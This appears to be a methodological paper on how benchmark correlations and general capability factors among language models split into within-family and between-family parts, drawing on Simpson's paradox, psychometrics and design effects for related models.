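# Within-family and across-family structure of language model capability correlations

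## Benchmark correlations, general factors and model families

Benchmarks measure how well language models perform on fixed sets of tasks, such as answering questions, writing programs or solving mathematical problems. Across large collections of models, scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. A model that beats others on a mathematics benchmark will usually beat them on a coding benchmark too, even though the questions are quite different. Psychologists have known of the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman attributed it to a single underlying quantity, general intelligence.

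Language models, however, come in families, such as several sizes trained by one developer with the same recipe, or hundreds of hobbyist adaptations of the same published model. The correlation between mathematics and coding can therefore arise in two ways. It may hold within a family, so that a developer's models with higher mathematics scores also tend to have higher coding scores. Or it may arise mainly because some developers make generally better models than others, while the two skills show little connection among any one developer's models. Most published correlations pool models from many developers and do not separate these cases.

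### Scores, components and factors

Every analysis of this kind starts from a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The scores below are invented and give the percentage of correct answers for nine models from three developers.

| Model | Developer | Mathematics | Coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 26 | 30 | 40 |
| A2 | A | 30 | 38 | 36 |
| A3 | A | 34 | 34 | 44 |
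| B1 | B | 46 | 46 | 56 |
| B2 | B | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| B3 | B | 54 | 42 | 64 |
| C1 | C | 66 | 70 | 61 |
| C2 | C | 70 | 66 | 69 |
| C3 | C | 74 | 74 | 65 |

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely two columns follow a straight line. Its numerator is the sum, over all models, of the product of each model's deviations from the two column means. Its denominator is the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared deviations. For mathematics and coding, r = 2,176 / √(2,496 × 2,112) = 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. The correlation is 0.92 between mathematics and knowledge, and 0.78 between coding and knowledge.

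Psychometricians call a pattern of positive correlations among all tests a positive manifold. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applies the term to language models, requiring every pairwise correlation between benchmarks to exceed zero and to be computed on at least five models with scores on both. The five-model minimum matters because real score matrices have many missing entries. Krakauer's matrix covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 42 per cent of its cells contain scores.

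Principal component analysis compresses the table by first rescaling each benchmark to mean zero and standard deviation one, then finding the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, with the squared weights adding up to one. This sum is the first principal component. In the invented table, the weights are 0.60 for mathematics, 0.57 for coding and 0.56 for knowledge, so the component is nearly a plain average. It accounts for 92 per cent of the total variance, so replacing the three columns with this one number would lose very little information. This is why researchers often interpret the first component as general capability.

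Factor analysis instead assumes that a few unobserved capabilities produce the scores and that each benchmark adds its own noise. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes this as x = Lf + e, where x holds one model's scores on all the benchmarks, f holds its values on the latent capabilities (the factors), and L holds the loadings that link each benchmark to each factor. The term e holds errors from sources specific to single benchmarks, such as an oddly worded prompt or an answer format that lowers some models' scores. Kearns points out that principal component analysis amounts to setting e to zero, which means the estimates of capability absorb the quirks of individual benchmarks.

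A general factor is a single latent variable on which all benchmarks load positively and which accounts for most of their shared variance. With standardised scores and a single factor, a benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains. The product of two benchmarks' loadings is the correlation that the factor model implies between them. Principal-component weights are on a different scale. Their squares must add up to one, so five equal weights would be only about 0.45 each.

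Finding a general factor in test scores does not establish what causes it. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical regularity in a set of test scores, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes the scores to move together. Several theories of human intelligence accept psychometric g but deny that psychological g exists, since tests that draw on overlapping sets of smaller skills would produce the same pattern.

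### One table, three correlations

A model family is a group of models that share a training recipe, a developer or a base model (a pretrained model that others are further trained from). Studies define families differently. Kearns gives the example of Llama 3.1, whose versions with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters count as one family despite very different amounts of training compute. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and model size is usually measured by how many there are. In the invented table, models from the same developer count as one family.

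The pooled correlation uses all nine rows, regardless of family. The between-family correlation uses only the family means: developer A averages 30 in mathematics and 34 in coding, B averages 50 and 46, and C averages 70 in both. The within-family correlation uses differences among models from the same developer. Analysts compute it either for a single family or for all models at once, after subtracting each family's mean from its members' scores. The table below uses the second method.

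| Pair of benchmarks | Pooled | Between families | Within families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and coding | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics and knowledge | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Coding and knowledge | 0.78 | 0.87 | −0.50 |

Mathematics and coding scores are very strongly correlated in the pooled data but nearly unrelated once the differences between developers are removed. Within individual families, the correlation is 0.5 for A and C and −0.5 for B, although correlations based on three models each would mean nothing in real data. Coding and knowledge are positively correlated in the pooled data but negatively correlated within families. A customer who chose the developer with the best coding average would also get good general knowledge, but one choosing among a single developer's models would tend to give up knowledge for better coding. This difference is not visible in the first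 principal component, which explains 92 per cent of the variance. The next section explains how the within-family and between-family parts combine, according to their variances, to give the pooled correlation.

### Results from pooled models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an early factor analysis of language models, used the results of 29 models on HELM, a public suite of language tasks. The models ranged from 0.41 to 530 billion parameters, and the newest dated from early 2023. The analysis covered 27 of HELM's 34 tasks, excluding those with too many missing scores, those without a clear cognitive basis and one near-duplicate. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56.

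Burnell and colleagues extracted three factors rather than one, the number suggested by a procedure that weighs fit against simplicity. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, language modelling (simply predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. These accounted for 33, 31 and 17 per cent of the variance, or 82 per cent in total (the figures are rounded). The model fit poorly, scoring 0.70 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and Kearns gives 0.90 as the conventional minimum. They had expected a poor fit because the sample was so small. A Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, also produced three factors, with much the same tasks on each.

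The three factors could still reflect a broader general factor, since comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling. Only the correlation between reasoning and language modelling was weak, at 0.22, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models, and kept 591. They used 12 tests, mostly from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. All correlations between the tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with a mean of 0.73. Correlations between tests in human cognitive batteries typically average 0.45 to 0.50.

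Ilić and Gignac had planned a model with one general factor above four broad abilities taken from the theory of human intelligence (fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, domain knowledge, and reading and writing). It failed, producing negative variances, which are impossible. A model with only a single factor also fitted badly. The model that worked had a general factor for all 12 tests, a smaller additional factor for the knowledge and reading tests, and extra correlations between three pairs of similar tests. In that model the general factor accounts for 65.6 per cent of the variance, calculated as the mean of the 12 squared loadings. The highest loading, 0.96, was for a composite of statistics, algebra and econometrics questions. Ilić and Gignac concede that using only verbal tests may have inflated the general factor somewhat.

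Neither study included a coding benchmark, so neither bears directly on mathematics and coding, but *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) does. It mainly introduces NeuroCognition, a benchmark adapted from clinical tests of reasoning, working memory and mental flexibility. To show what existing benchmarks already capture, it also reports a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on 10 of them, taken from the leaderboard of the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than expected from random data, kept one factor. That factor explained 75 per cent of the variance.

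All ten loadings were high, ranging from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The competition-mathematics benchmark AIME 2025 loaded at 0.870 and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench at 0.926. The product of these two loadings implies a pooled correlation of about 0.81 between mathematics and coding.

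The figures of 65.6 and 75 per cent come from different tests and different models, and the share depends heavily on which tests and models are included, so the increase does not establish a trend. Krakauer finds that the first principal component explains 90 per cent of the variance across five benchmarks, using the 19 models that had scores on all of them, but warns that so small a sample supports only provisional conclusions. Even in that sample, the correlation between HumanEval (a coding test) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) is only 0.04.

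### Models as independent subjects

Factor analysis of human test scores treats the people tested as independent samples from a population. The three larger studies treat models the same way. They count each row in the final table as one full observation, regardless of who made the model or what it was derived from.

Krakauer rejects the assumption because developers design each model to improve on its predecessors. Early models do badly on everything and later ones do well, which by itself raises the correlations. Developers also train on overlapping collections of internet text and optimise for benchmarks they know. Kearns doubts that there is a stable population to draw from, since companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the stock of models changes quickly. Models also differ from people in that developers choose their size, which affects most scores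 at once. Two versions of one base model inherit much of the same profile, so including both comes close to counting one case twice.

Of the 29 models in the study by Burnell and colleagues, OpenAI made nine, Cohere eight and AI21 four, so three companies account for 21. The reasoning factor depends even more on a single developer. Two versions of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model, both with 175 billion parameters, score 3.58 and 3.11 on it, and the next model, from Anthropic, scores 1.04. The two InstructGPT models contribute about 78 per cent of the total variation in reasoning, measured as the sum of the squared published scores. The factor may therefore reflect what OpenAI did to one line of models as much as how reasoning varies among models in general.

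Ilić and Gignac tried to keep near-copies out of their sample. They first removed them with a clustering algorithm and then, among models with the same number of parameters, treated two as duplicates if 20 or fewer single-character edits would turn one name into the other. This removed 85 per cent of the original rows. Two less strict samples, of 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results, which is decent evidence that outright clones did not create the general factor. It is weaker evidence that model families did not, because two hobbyists' adaptations of the same base model can both stay in the sample if their names are long and different enough. The median model had 7.24 billion parameters, about the size of Mistral 7B, a widely adapted base model, so a good part of the 591 models may well derive from it.

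Haznitrama and colleagues describe their 156 models as distinct, and their account of the factor analysis includes no term for developer or family. The 0.81 correlation between mathematics and coding that their loadings imply is therefore pooled across developers and families. Within each developer's models, the correlation could be just as strong, or as weak as the 0.17 in the invented table.

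## What pooling families does to a correlation

A pooled correlation mixes differences between families with differences within them. If we know each model's family, we can use an exact formula to calculate how much each kind of difference contributes.

### Splitting the covariance

A model's distance from the overall mean on a benchmark x has two parts, its distance from its own family's mean and the family mean's distance from the overall mean:

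score − overall mean = (score − family mean) + (family mean − overall mean)

The same split applies to a second benchmark, y. The covariance of x and y is the average, over all models, of the product of the two distances from the overall means. Writing each distance as its two parts and multiplying out gives four terms. Two of them are mixed, because they multiply a within-family distance on one benchmark by a family-mean distance on the other. These mixed terms come to nothing. Every model in a family shares the same family-mean distance, while the within-family distances add up to zero, as distances from a mean always do. That leaves

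total covariance = within-family covariance + between-family covariance

Putting x in the place of y gives the same rule for variances. Let h be the share of a benchmark's variance that lies between families. If h is 0, all families have the same mean, and if h is 1, all members of a family have the same score. Dividing the covariance equation by the standard deviations of x and y turns it into an equation for correlations:

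r_pooled = √(h_x h_y) × r_between + √((1 − h_x)(1 − h_y)) × r_within

Here r_between weights each family by its number of models, and r_within is the version computed for all models at once.

In the previous section's invented table of nine models, the sum of products for mathematics and coding was 2,176, of which 2,160 came from differences between the developers' means and 16 from differences among each developer's models. The share h is 0.96 for mathematics and 0.95 for coding, so the between-family correlation of 0.98 gets a weight of about 0.96 and the within-family correlation of 0.17 gets a weight of about 0.04. The within-family term contributes less than 0.01 to the pooled correlation of 0.95. Even a perfect trade-off inside every family, with r_within at −1, would have lowered the pooled correlation only to 0.90.

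*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) gives the same formula in a rearranged form, with the between-group correlation on the left. Sociologists at the time often correlated district averages because they had no figures for individuals, and Robinson wanted to know whether those correlations could substitute for individual ones. In the 1930 United States census, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across nine large regions. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive across individuals (0.118) but negative across states (−0.526) and regions (−0.619). About 10 per cent of foreign-born people were illiterate, against 3 per cent of the native-born, yet regions with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy.

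If people correspond to models and regions to families, Robinson's individual correlation is the pooled one and his regional correlation is the between-family one. Just as his regional correlation rose from 0.773 to 0.946 when the regions were broader, the between-family correlation depends partly on how broadly an analyst defines families. Weighting regions by population barely changed his result (0.946 with weights, 0.944 without), but weighting families by size could matter a good deal for language models, where one family may have three members and another several hundred.

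### Two examples in which the sign changes

The two data sets below each contain three families of three models. Each pair of numbers gives one model's scores on benchmarks x and y, in points above or below the overall mean.

| Data set | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | (−30, −10), (−20, −20), (−10, −30) | (−10, 10), (0, 0), (10, −10) | (10, 30), (20, 20), (30, 10) |
| (b) | (−30, 10), (−20, 20), (−10, 30) | (−10, −10), (0, 0), (10, 10) | (10, −30), (20, −20), (30, −10) |

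In data set (a), the family means are (−20, −20), (0, 0) and (20, 20), so the between-family correlation is +1. Within each family, x rises by 10 points whenever y falls by 10, so the within-family correlation is −1. On each benchmark, the family means contribute 3 × (20² + 0² + 20²) = 2,400 to the sum of squares, and the differences within families contribute 3 × (10² + 0² + 10²) = 600. The between-family share is therefore h = 2,400 / 3,000 = 0.8, and the pooled correlation is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = +0.6.

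If all nine models used about the same amount of training compute, family 3 has higher compute efficiency than family 1, since it scores higher on both benchmarks with the same resources. Within every family, however, the developer has gained on x only by losing on y, perhaps by tuning successive versions for different uses. The pooled +0.6 reflects the efficiency differences and hides this trade-off, so reading it as evidence that improving x also improves y would be wrong for every family in the sample.

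Data set (b) reverses both relations. The family means are (−20, 20), (0, 0) and (20, −20), and inside each family the two scores rise together. The share h is again 0.8, so the pooled correlation is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6. The families specialise, with family 1 strong on y and weak on x, and family 3 the other way round. Yet each developer's better models are better at both, as one would expect if they differed only in size. From the pooled correlation alone, a reader might infer a conflict between the two skills, but no developer faces one within its own line of models.

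*Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) describes a well-known human parallel to (a). People who work faster on mental tests also tend to be more accurate, because some people are better at the tests than others, but any one person who speeds up makes more mistakes. For (b), the paper repeats a hypothetical case in which coffee makes everybody more neurotic, but the people who drink the most are less neurotic because they worry less about their health.

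The pooled correlation also depends on which members of each family are in the sample. If the steps inside each family in (a) were 20 points rather than 10, h would fall to 0.5 and the pooled correlation to zero. With steps of 30 points, the pooled correlation would be −0.38. In both cases the between-family correlation would still be +1 and the within-family correlation −1. A leaderboard that lists only each developer's middle-sized models could therefore show a positive correlation, and adding the smallest and largest models from the same families could make it negative.

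### Reversal and weakening

These sign changes are examples of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in pooled data vanishes or changes sign within the groups. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley. In the simplified figures that Kievit and colleagues use, the university admitted 84 per cent of men and 78 per cent of women. One faculty, however, admitted 97 per cent of women and 91 per cent of men, and the other admitted 33 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men. Women did better in both faculties but worse overall because 30 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent of men, applied to the faculty that rejected most applicants. Some writers call it Robinson's paradox when the measurements are continuous, as benchmark scores are.

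In a simulation cited by Kievit and colleagues, complete reversals, where both groups show the opposite sign to the total, occurred in 1.67 per cent of randomly filled tables with two groups, two treatments and two outcomes. That percentage does not apply to benchmark scores, which do not resemble randomly filled tables. The decomposition is more useful because it gives the condition for a reversal. If h is the same for both benchmarks and the correlations at the two levels have opposite signs, the pooled correlation takes the between-family sign whenever h / (1 − h) is larger than the size of r_within divided by the size of r_between. With r_between at 0.9 and r_within at −0.3, that happens once h exceeds 0.25, so a mild trade-off inside families can disappear from the pooled data even when three-quarters of the variance lies inside families.

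When the correlations within and across families are both positive, pooling can change only the size of the correlation, not its sign. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, points out that holding another variable constant often changes the size of a correlation, and that a reversal is one form of the same phenomenon. Robinson's first pair of correlations, 0.946 and 0.203, are both positive, but using one in place of the other would still be misleading. For language models, a strong pooled correlation probably becomes weaker within families. A later section covers the benchmarks MATH and MuSR, whose correlation does change sign in real data once model size and release date are taken into account.

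A correlation that weakens within families can matter as much in practice as one that reverses. The squared correlation is the share of variance in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other explains. If a pooled correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.3 within families, that share drops from 36 to 9 per cent, and mathematics scores are little help in predicting which of a developer's models codes best.

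The pooled correlation is guaranteed to lie between the within-family and across-family correlations only if h is the same for both benchmarks. Hamaker (2024), in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, stresses that the pooled correlation is a weighted sum and not a weighted average, because the two weights usually add up to less than one. Hamaker's online supplement, *cross sectional correlation*, gives an example in which h is 0.1 for one variable and 0.9 for the other, so both weights are 0.3. With a between-person correlation of 0.5 and a within-person correlation of 0.32, the pooled correlation is only 0.25, weaker than either.

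Something similar could happen with a coding benchmark on which developers differ greatly and a reading benchmark on which scores vary mostly with model size. Most of the variation in coding would lie between families and most of the variation in reading within them, so little of the variation in one would be matched by variation in the other. A low pooled correlation, such as the 0.04 that Krakauer found between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, therefore does not rule out stronger correlations both within and between families.

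Hamaker also warns against confusing r_within with the average of the correlations within each group. In another example, half the people have a variance of 1.25 on both variables and the other half a variance of 5, while the covariance is 1 for everyone. Their correlations are 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5. But r_within divides the average covariance by the average variance, which gives 1 / 3.125 = 0.32, because people whose scores vary more get more weight. Robinson described his within-area term as a population-weighted average of the areas' correlations, but that average equals the exact term only under special conditions, such as when every area has the same spread. For language models, a family with sizes from 1 billion to 400 billion parameters will dominate r_within, while a family of three similar models will hardly affect it.

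Correlations can also differ between families in ways that a single within-family figure hides. In the invented table of the previous section, the figure of 0.17 came from two families at 0.5 and one at −0.5. Kievit and colleagues give a real example from a study of 307 children and adolescents, which found no overall correlation between intelligence and cortical thickness. The correlation was negative in early childhood and moderately positive, at 0.3, in late childhood. An analyst should therefore check each family separately, preferably on a plot with a different colour for each, before trusting the combined figure.

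Small families create a problem for r_between as well. The decomposition is exact for the models in the sample, but the mean of three models is only a rough estimate of what the developer's recipe produces in general, because it includes those models' individual deviations. *Observed Correlations between Person-means Depend on Within-person Correlations* (2024) discusses this effect for people measured repeatedly. Suppose that families' true levels on two benchmarks are unrelated, that these levels vary as much as models do within a family, and that the correlation within families is 0.8. With three models per family, a third of the within-family covariance carries over into the means, and their expected correlation is about (0.8 / 3) / (1 + 1/3) = 0.2 rather than zero. With ten models per family, it falls to 0.07. Factor models that estimate both levels at once can allow for this effect.

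### From one correlation to a general factor

The formula applies to every pair of benchmarks, so pooling also affects factor analysis. If six benchmarks each have half their variance between families, and every pair has an r_between of 0.9 and an r_within of 0.3, then every pooled correlation is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

When all the correlations are equal, the first principal component is the plain average of the standardised scores, apart from a constant, and its share of the variance is (1 + 5r) / 6. This gives three quite different impressions of the same models:

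| Level | Correlation between benchmarks | Share of variance on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.6 | 67% |
| Within families | 0.3 | 42% |
| Between families | 0.9 | 92% |

The component has the same weights at all three levels, about 0.41 for every benchmark, but its importance differs by a factor of more than two. An analyst who compared only the weights would miss this difference and conclude that the same general capability appears at every level. Differences between families also account for more of the variance in the pooled component (69 per cent) than in any single benchmark (h is 0.5 for each). This is because adding six scores averages out much of what is specific to each benchmark, and the benchmarks here mostly share the differences between families.

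If r_within were zero, the pooled correlation would be 0.45 and the first component would still account for 54 per cent of the variance. Within families there would be no general factor, and each of the six components would account for a sixth of the variance. The factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found in 156 models explained 75 per cent of the variance, which implies an average correlation between benchmarks of about 0.75. That average is equally compatible with correlations of 0.75 both within and between families, and with no correlation within families if 80 per cent of the variance lies between families and their means correlate at 0.94. The second possibility is rather extreme, but a pooled factor analysis cannot rule it out.

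Psychologists have found that the number of factors can differ too. Kievit and colleagues summarise simulations in which each person's scores varied over time along two, three or four separate dimensions. When the researchers took one measurement from each person and analysed them together, a single-factor model could still fit adequately. *Ergodic subspace analysis* (von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle, 2020) reports that in real data on cognitive abilities, the general factor that dominates differences between people seems to explain far less of the variation in one person's results. But some narrower dimensions seem to appear at both levels, so even if the general factor is weak within families, some structure could still carry over from one level to the other.

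### The argument in psychology

Peter Molenaar's *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004) made this problem central to a debate about psychological method. "Idiographic" refers to the study of single individuals. Most psychological research measures many people once and then describes the results as if they showed how a person works. Molenaar objected that this inference is valid only if the process is ergodic, meaning that following one individual for a long time gives the same statistics as observing the whole population at one moment.

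*Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) lists two conditions for ergodicity. The process must be stationary, meaning that its averages, variances and correlations do not change over time, and homogeneous, meaning that they are the same for every individual. Different averages are enough to violate the second condition, even if an effect is the same in everyone. In a hypothetical example, a drink makes everyone less anxious by the same amount, but people who drink more are more anxious on average. The correlation between drinking and anxiety is then negative within each person but positive across people.

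Both data sets in the table above have this structure, with the same relations inside each family but different family means. Language model families fail the homogeneity condition whenever their average scores differ (h > 0). They are also hardly stationary, because developers keep changing their recipes. Molenaar's objection therefore applies to them at least as strongly as to people.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and Van Heerden argued in 2003 that a factor estimated from differences between people can explain only those differences. Higher general intelligence may explain why one person outscores another, but it does not follow that general intelligence operates in either person while they solve a problem. The standard factor model gives each person one fixed position on the factor, so the factor cannot explain variation in that person's answers. Weinberger replied in 2015 that if a latent variable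 is a cause at all, it must be a cause within individuals. In *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom credits this objection with making clear how strong the assumptions behind such models are.

The 2003 argument limits what a pooled general factor can establish about language models. Such a factor may describe why one developer's models outscore another's, but within-family data are needed to determine whether it also distinguishes models made by the same developer. Whether anything corresponding to it operates inside a single model is a separate question.

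The comparison with people is imperfect on this last point. Psychologists who study variation within a person measure the same person many times, whereas a within-family correlation is calculated across separate models, though these are more similar than models from different families. The nearest equivalent to following one person would be to test a single model repeatedly during its training.

### Choosing the level

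The within-family correlation removes differences between developers. Those differences are real, and some questions are about them, so the pooled correlation is not just a distorted version of the within-family one. Borsboom and Haslbeck, in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, describe psychology as divided between two traditions, one studying how people function and the other how they differ from each other. The two traditions often use similar-looking statistical models to answer different questions.

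Someone who runs a leaderboard might want to drop a coding benchmark because its pooled correlation with mathematics is 0.95. That correlation is the right guide for readers who want to guess how well an unfamiliar model codes from its mathematics score alone, as long as the model resembles those in the sample. Readers who compare developers need the between-family correlation. Readers who have already chosen a developer and are deciding which of its models to use need only the within-family correlation, and if that is 0.17, the leaderboard should keep the coding benchmark for them.

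Causal claims are harder, because the choice of level depends on what caused the differences between families. Suppose a researcher claims that training on more mathematics makes models better at coding. If some developers have larger budgets, and money improves both scores, the scores will be correlated across families even if mathematics does nothing for coding. Subtracting each family's mean removes the budget's influence, at least if the budget is the same for all models in a family. But if developers differ mainly in how much mathematics they put into the recipe that all their models share, subtracting the means removes the differences that could reveal an effect. A researcher cannot tell from the scores alone which is the case. Arah argues that whether to adjust for a third variable is a causal question that a statistical criterion cannot settle.

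Kievit and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, warn that dividing data into subgroups sometimes creates spurious associations. Grouping language models by their total score would do this. Among models with the same total on mathematics and coding, a higher score on one means a lower score on the other, so every group would show a perfect negative correlation regardless of how the two skills are related. Families defined by a shared developer or base model avoid this error because membership does not depend on the scores, but groups found by clustering the scores may not avoid it.

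Kievit and colleagues advise researchers to decide first at which level their proposed explanation operates, then collect data at that level, and intervene where possible. Intervening on people is often difficult, since nobody can raise a person's general intelligence by a set amount. Developers of language models can train two copies of a base model, one with extra mathematics, and compare how well they write programs. This tests the effect of that training on that model without relying on a correlation at either level.

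## Choosing the families and counting independent models

The formula in the previous section can split a correlation under any grouping of models, so the analyst first has to decide which models belong together. That decision determines what a within-family correlation measures and how many independent observations the data contain, which is usually far fewer than the number of rows in the score matrix.

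### Four kinds of family

| Family | What stays constant | What varies | What a positive correlation between mathematics and coding means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size series from one recipe | Data and training method | Model size and training compute | Both skills improve with scale |
| Fine-tunes of one base model | Pretraining and size | Later training | Tuning that helps one skill tends to help the other |
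| Successive releases from one developer | The company and some of its methods | Nearly everything else | The developer has improved both over time |
| Reasoning settings of one model | All parameters | Length of reasoning before the answer | Both skills gain from longer reasoning |

Suppose mathematics and coding scores correlate at 0.9 within size series and at −0.2 among fine-tunes of one base model. These figures are compatible because larger models from the same recipe do better at both skills, while tuning a base model for one skill may weaken the other.

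Successive releases give the weakest control. A developer may change the data, network design, compute and post-training (everything done after pretraining) between generations, so a correlation within such a family has much the same causes as the pooled one, including general progress over time. Reasoning settings give the strongest control. Users can choose how long some models work on a problem before answering, and leaderboards often list each setting as a separate entry. Correlations among these entries show how benchmark scores change with longer reasoning, but not how they change with training. Unless the aim is to study longer reasoning, it is better to keep one setting per model.

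Published definitions differ too. Kearns describes a size-series definition, in which members of a family share one straight line relating capability to the logarithm of training compute. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) puts fine-tuned models in a separate family from their base models, so Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct (the version trained to follow instructions) count as two families. This keeps post-training roughly constant within each family, but it makes families smaller, and any effect of instruction training appears as a difference between families rather than variation within one.

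### Models that do not fit

Ilić and Gignac point out that there is no accepted criterion for what makes a model distinct. They suggest a continuum, from new architectures trained from scratch down to replicas and clones, with ordinary fine-tunes in the lower half. An analyst still has to classify every model, and four cases cause most of the difficulty.

Merged models combine the parameters of two or more existing models, often by averaging them. A merge can join a base model's family if all its parents come from that base model. Otherwise, the simplest rule is to leave it out of the main analysis and add it back as a check, though this shrinks the sample. Merges kept in a family may score between their parents, which would make the family look more uniform than it would if every model were fine-tuned independently.

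A distilled model learns from the output of another model, its teacher, which may belong to a different developer. For example, DeepSeek has released Qwen and Llama models that it trained on the output of its own R1. Assigning a distilled model to its base model's family is reasonable because developers document the base more often than the teacher. But the distilled model may also resemble models in the teacher's family, in which case the two families are not independent. Where developers disclose the teacher, repeating the analysis with distilled models assigned to the teacher's family shows whether this choice changes the results.

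Closed developers often offer only two or three sizes per generation. With only two models, the correlation between two benchmarks is always +1 or −1 (unless the models tie on a benchmark), so a separate correlation for a two-model family is useless. These small families can still contribute to the family means and to the combined within-family figure, where a family of two adds one independent difference. Even so, the within-family figure mostly describes open families with many members, although closed developers make many of the strongest models. Combining several generations would give a closed developer a bigger family, but the models would then form a series of successive releases instead of a series of sizes.

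Base-model labels are often missing or wrong, and a later section deals with this problem on a large leaderboard. A model's architecture and parameter count can rule out some candidate base models, and its output can help with the rest. *PhyloLM* (2024) adapts methods from genetics to infer how models are related, treating a context as a gene and the tokens (pieces of text) that a model produces there as its variants. It needs neither training information nor access to the parameters. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) clusters 37 models by the errors they share on MMLU-Pro. However, models with similar output tend to have similar scores, so families built this way would exaggerate the between-family share of variance. It is safer to use such methods only to fill in or check labels, preferably with questions from outside the benchmarks under study, and to drop models whose origin remains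 unclear.

### The effective number of models

The Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, had results for 4,576 models when it closed in March 2025. According to Kearns, they represented only 64 architectures. Many entries are fine-tunes, merges or quantizations (copies that store the parameters less precisely) of a few base models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call this pseudo-replication in *AI Cartography*. Treating the entries as independent makes estimates look too precise and pulls the factor structure towards what is typical of the largest families.

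Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. It uses m, the number of models per family, and the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance that lies between families. The ICC is also the correlation between the scores of two models from the same family. It corresponds to h in the previous section, except that h is somewhat too high when families are small, because their means include some within-family variation.

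If each model's score has variance σ², the sum of m independent scores has variance mσ². For m models in one family, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ICC × σ², so the variance of the sum is mσ² × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]. The factor in square brackets is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

effective sample size = number of models / design effect

If 4,000 submissions come from 40 base models, so that m = 100, and the ICC is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7 and the effective sample size is 4,000 / 30.7, or about 130. Adding 36,000 more fine-tunes of the same base models would raise it only to 133. Adding 100 submissions from one new base model would raise it slightly more.

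Unequal family sizes reduce the effective sample size further. The m in the formula then becomes the sum of the squared family sizes divided by the total number of models. If four of the 40 base models had 700 submissions each and the other 36 shared the remaining 1,200 equally, m would be 500 and the effective sample size about 27.

These numbers apply to an average score. A correlation depends on products of deviations, which are less alike within families than the scores are. If scores are normally distributed, both benchmarks have the same ICC, and the correlation is the same within and across families, then the ICC of the products is the square of the ICC of the scores, 0.09 rather than 0.3. With 4,000 submissions split equally among 40 families, the effective sample size for a pooled correlation is then about 400. A correlation of 0.6 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of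 0.53 to 0.66, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 if all the submissions were independent. Benchmark scores meet these conditions only roughly, so resampling, described below, is a better way to get the interval.

The correction is wrong for comparisons inside families. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. With an ICC of 0.258 within prompts, the 2,400 answers were worth only 407 independent ones for comparing groups of prompts. But every model answered every prompt, so differences between prompts cancelled out when comparing models, which made that comparison more precise. Similarly, subtracting family means removes whatever the members have in common. In the example of 40 base models, a between-family correlation has 40 observations, while a within-family correlation has up to 3,960 (4,000 minus the 40 estimated means). The 3,960 is an overestimate because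 some fine-tunes derive from other fine-tunes and form smaller families within the family.

### How far related models err alike

The design effect summarizes relatedness in a single number. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined relatedness question by question. They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

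When two models both answered a question on the Open LLM Leaderboard wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with 13 per cent for random choices among the wrong answers. On HELM, where questions have fewer options, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent. A regression on the Open LLM Leaderboard data estimated that two models from different companies and with different architectures would agree about 40 per cent of the time, with other variables at their averages. A shared company added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture 7.6, bringing the estimate to about 54 per cent for a pair that shared both. On HELM, where architectures are often secret, a shared company added only 2.2 points. In a third data set, in which 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.021 higher if they shared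 a company, a difference not clearly distinguishable from zero.

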